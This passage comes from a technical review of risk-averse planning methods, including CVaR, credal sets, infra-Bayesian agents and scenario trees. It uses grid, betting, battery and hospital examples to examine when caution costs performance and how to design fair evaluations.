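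GBOP, another planner designed to be robust, often got stuck in the reefs. Beard and colleagues suggest that its worst-case estimates were uninformative because, with so many possible winds, it almost never met the same situation twice. A rule that assumes the worst can't choose well if the worst case looks much the same for every action. Beard and colleagues measured safety by the average number of steps in the reefs, so these results don't show how bad the worst voyages were.

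### Where caution looked cheap

Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning*, controlled a simulated battery that stores electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Their controller plans with a *scenario tree*, a small set of branching price forecasts, and a CVaR term in its objective penalizes the most costly branches. They used reinforcement learning to decide which forecasts should share a branch, and tested the controller on 200 new price series.

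The learned trees earned the highest profit of the realistic methods and had a better lower tail. Their lead was largest when the controller had few forecasts. With more forecasts, a controller that used only the average forecast nearly matched them. That controller has a single branch, so its CVaR equals its mean cost and the penalty doesn't affect its choices. The cautious controller never earned less than this risk-neutral one.

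This is good evidence that caution need not reduce mean reward, but the setting was favourable. Pavirani and colleagues drew the forecasts from the same process that generated the prices, so neither controller was tested with a wrong model. Their main comparison was also between ways of building trees rather than attitudes to risk. All the tree-based methods had the same objective, and the learned trees summarised the future in a way that was more useful for meeting it.

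Mirzanejad and colleagues provide weaker evidence from experiments on four small grids, where they compared their planner with an earlier method that maximises the same CVaR. At the 10% level, their planner was better by a median of 7.2 points on the tail and 6.1 on the mean. At the 5% level, it was worse on both, by 4.4 and 11.0 points.

Since both methods were equally cautious, these differences don't measure how much caution reduces performance. At a level of 100%, where both maximise the mean, the new planner still scored more than 9 points higher. Much of its lead therefore probably comes from better optimisation.

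The betting game compares different attitudes to risk. A player starts with 5 units and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. A bet wins its own value 70% of the time, wins ten times its value 5% of the time, and otherwise loses. The cost is how far the player's final total falls short of 100.

| What the plan optimises | Mean cost | 20% CVaR of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 61.7 | 97.9 |
| Rank-weighted average, r(p) = p² | 62.0 | 96.6 |
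| 20% CVaR | 95.0 | 95.0 |

The mildly cautious rank-weighted plan lowered the tail cost by 1.3 points here and raised the mean cost by only 0.4. The CVaR plan raised the mean cost much more because it never bets.

Never betting isn't the best plan even by its own criterion. A player who bet 1 unit in every round would do better on both mean cost (about 85.5) and 20% CVaR (about 93.3), as calculated from the rules of the game.

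The planner's search method probably explains the mistake. It works backwards from the last round and picks the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the game. Any single bet loses 25% of the time, so the worst 20% of its outcomes are all losses. The planner therefore rejects a bet in the last round, then in every earlier round. It later checks whether changing one decision would improve the whole plan, but adding one bet never does. Ten bets together do improve it, because wins usually outnumber losses even in bad games. This is the difference between a nested CVaR and the CVaR of a whole trip. Mirzanejad and colleagues quote two plans from an earlier study that were also built for the 20% CVaR. These plans had tail costs of about 91.8 and mean costs of 75.3 and 82.9. Never betting was worse than either, by about 3 points on the tail and 12 to 20 points on the mean.

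Mirzanejad and colleagues report that their plan, which never bets, is within a tiny fraction of a point of the optimum. They explain that this guarantee holds only for the simplified problem the planner solves.

### When an agent is too afraid to learn

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution hurt its performance when only 1% of worlds were risky. Its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that expected 1% of worlds to be risky. An agent would get a regret of 39.6 by choosing the worse option 99 times out of 100.

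The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs. The 95th percentile of regret was 4.8 for the Bayesian agent and 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. These percentiles do not reflect the catastrophes, because they occurred in fewer than 5% of runs. An evaluator who looked only at them would think the Bayesian agent was better in every respect.

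The cautious agent couldn't easily have discovered that it was safe. It could only find out whether an option was a trap by choosing it, and a trap that goes off 1% of the time looks harmless for a long while. Starting from even odds, a Bayesian agent would need more than 300 choices without a disaster to bring the probability of a trap below 4%, but each run had only 100.

The credal planner on the grid has a similar problem. Suppose the hazard cells were harmless and the planner knew that the detour was safe. It would switch to the short route after 11 safe visits to each hazard cell if it compared lowest plausible means, and after about 134 if it compared 10% CVaRs. An agent that learned only from its own driving would never enter a hazard cell, so it would keep taking the detour and losing 18 points per trip.

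Löhr and colleagues' experiment can't show this drawback, because they supplied the records and the hazards were real. In practice, the missing data has to come from another source, such as a mentor or low-speed trials, where a crash does little damage. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Excess caution can come from poor information as well as from the rule itself. Löhr and colleagues simulated a hospital that decides whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 points for sending a patient with sepsis home and 8 for admitting a healthy one. Minimising the expected penalty gave a mean penalty of 1.63 and a CVaR of 10.2. Their credal method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the mean only to 1.97.

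Applying the same CVaR rule to a single predicted distribution also reduced the tail cost, but the mean cost was roughly three times as high because the rule sent nearly every patient to intensive care. Admitting everyone would give a mean cost of 5.8 points (calculated from the study's mix of patients). The credal method could be more selective because its uncertainty varied from patient to patient. Its advantage over the other cautious methods disappeared when there were 30 training examples of the rarest kind of sepsis instead of 6.

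### Winning on one's own measure

When an agent knows the true probabilities and plans perfectly, the policy that maximises 10% CVaR scores at least as high on that measure as any other policy. If it scores highest, that shows the optimisation worked, but not that 10% CVaR was a good measure to choose. Another policy scoring higher is more informative, and in the betting game this exposed a fault in the planner.

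Löhr and colleagues evaluated the planners on the 10% CVaR, which the credal planner was also optimizing. This partly explains why it beat the point-estimate planner on that measure. It also beat the CVaR planner, which had the same objective and the same records, so that difference must come from the credal set.

However, the choice of environment can decide that comparison too. Suppose each hazard cell had a 1% crash risk instead of 10%, and nothing else changed. The short route would then have a mean return of 30.7 and a 10% CVaR of 19.2, both higher than the detour's. The credal planner would still take the detour, even though it was trying to maximise CVaR. After 50 safe visits to each cell, its credal set would still include a crash risk of 3.7% per cell, or 10.8% for the whole road, which is enough for crashes to make up the entire worst tenth of drives.

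A fair test needs both environments that suit each rule and environments that don't. Unsuitable environments are harder to choose because they must violate the specific assumption that the rule relies on.

| Method | What it relies on | A test that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR planner with point estimates | The records already include the hazard | Few records of each hazard cell |
| Credal planner | The true risk lies within the credal set | Records from dry roads, then driving on ice |
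| Infra-Bayesian agent | Avoiding a possible trap costs little | Worlds that are nearly all safe |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | A correct model and a careful mentor | A mentor who sometimes crashes |
| Learned scenario trees | Accurate forecasts | Forecasts that underestimate price shocks |

We know what both failures look like because Löhr and colleagues ran the test in the first row and Aryal and colleagues ran the one in the third.

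The evaluator should also score every method on several criteria, including some that none of the methods optimises. For the grid, these could be the mean, the 10% CVaR, the crash rate and the largest regret. Scoring the sailing task on reefs alone would favour full pessimism without showing how much reward it loses.

Cautious rules often have an extra setting to tune, so the rules they are compared with should get equal tuning. Beard and colleagues tried a range of attitudes and found their 10% gain with the moderate ones. An evaluator could test whether that gain recurs by choosing the attitude on one set of voyages, giving the standard planner the same number of attempts to adjust its own settings, and comparing the two on new voyages.

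A fair comparison should also give the ordinary agent a sensible prior and a realistic crash penalty. Löhr and colleagues' point-estimate planner has neither, since it estimates zero risk after eight safe visits and loses only 8 points for a crash. An alternative agent could still maximise mean return but start by treating every crash risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k safe visits to a cell, it would estimate the risk there as 1/(k + 2), or 10% after eight.

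If a crash cost 100 points, this agent would stay on the detour until it had records of at least 20 safe visits to each of the three hazard cells on a road. At the true risk of 10%, the chance of getting such a record is about 0.2%, so the agent would almost never crash, even though it uses neither CVaR nor a credal set. Löhr and colleagues show that a credal set corrects the overconfidence of a point estimate, but they would need to include an agent like this one to show that a credal set does so better than a prior.
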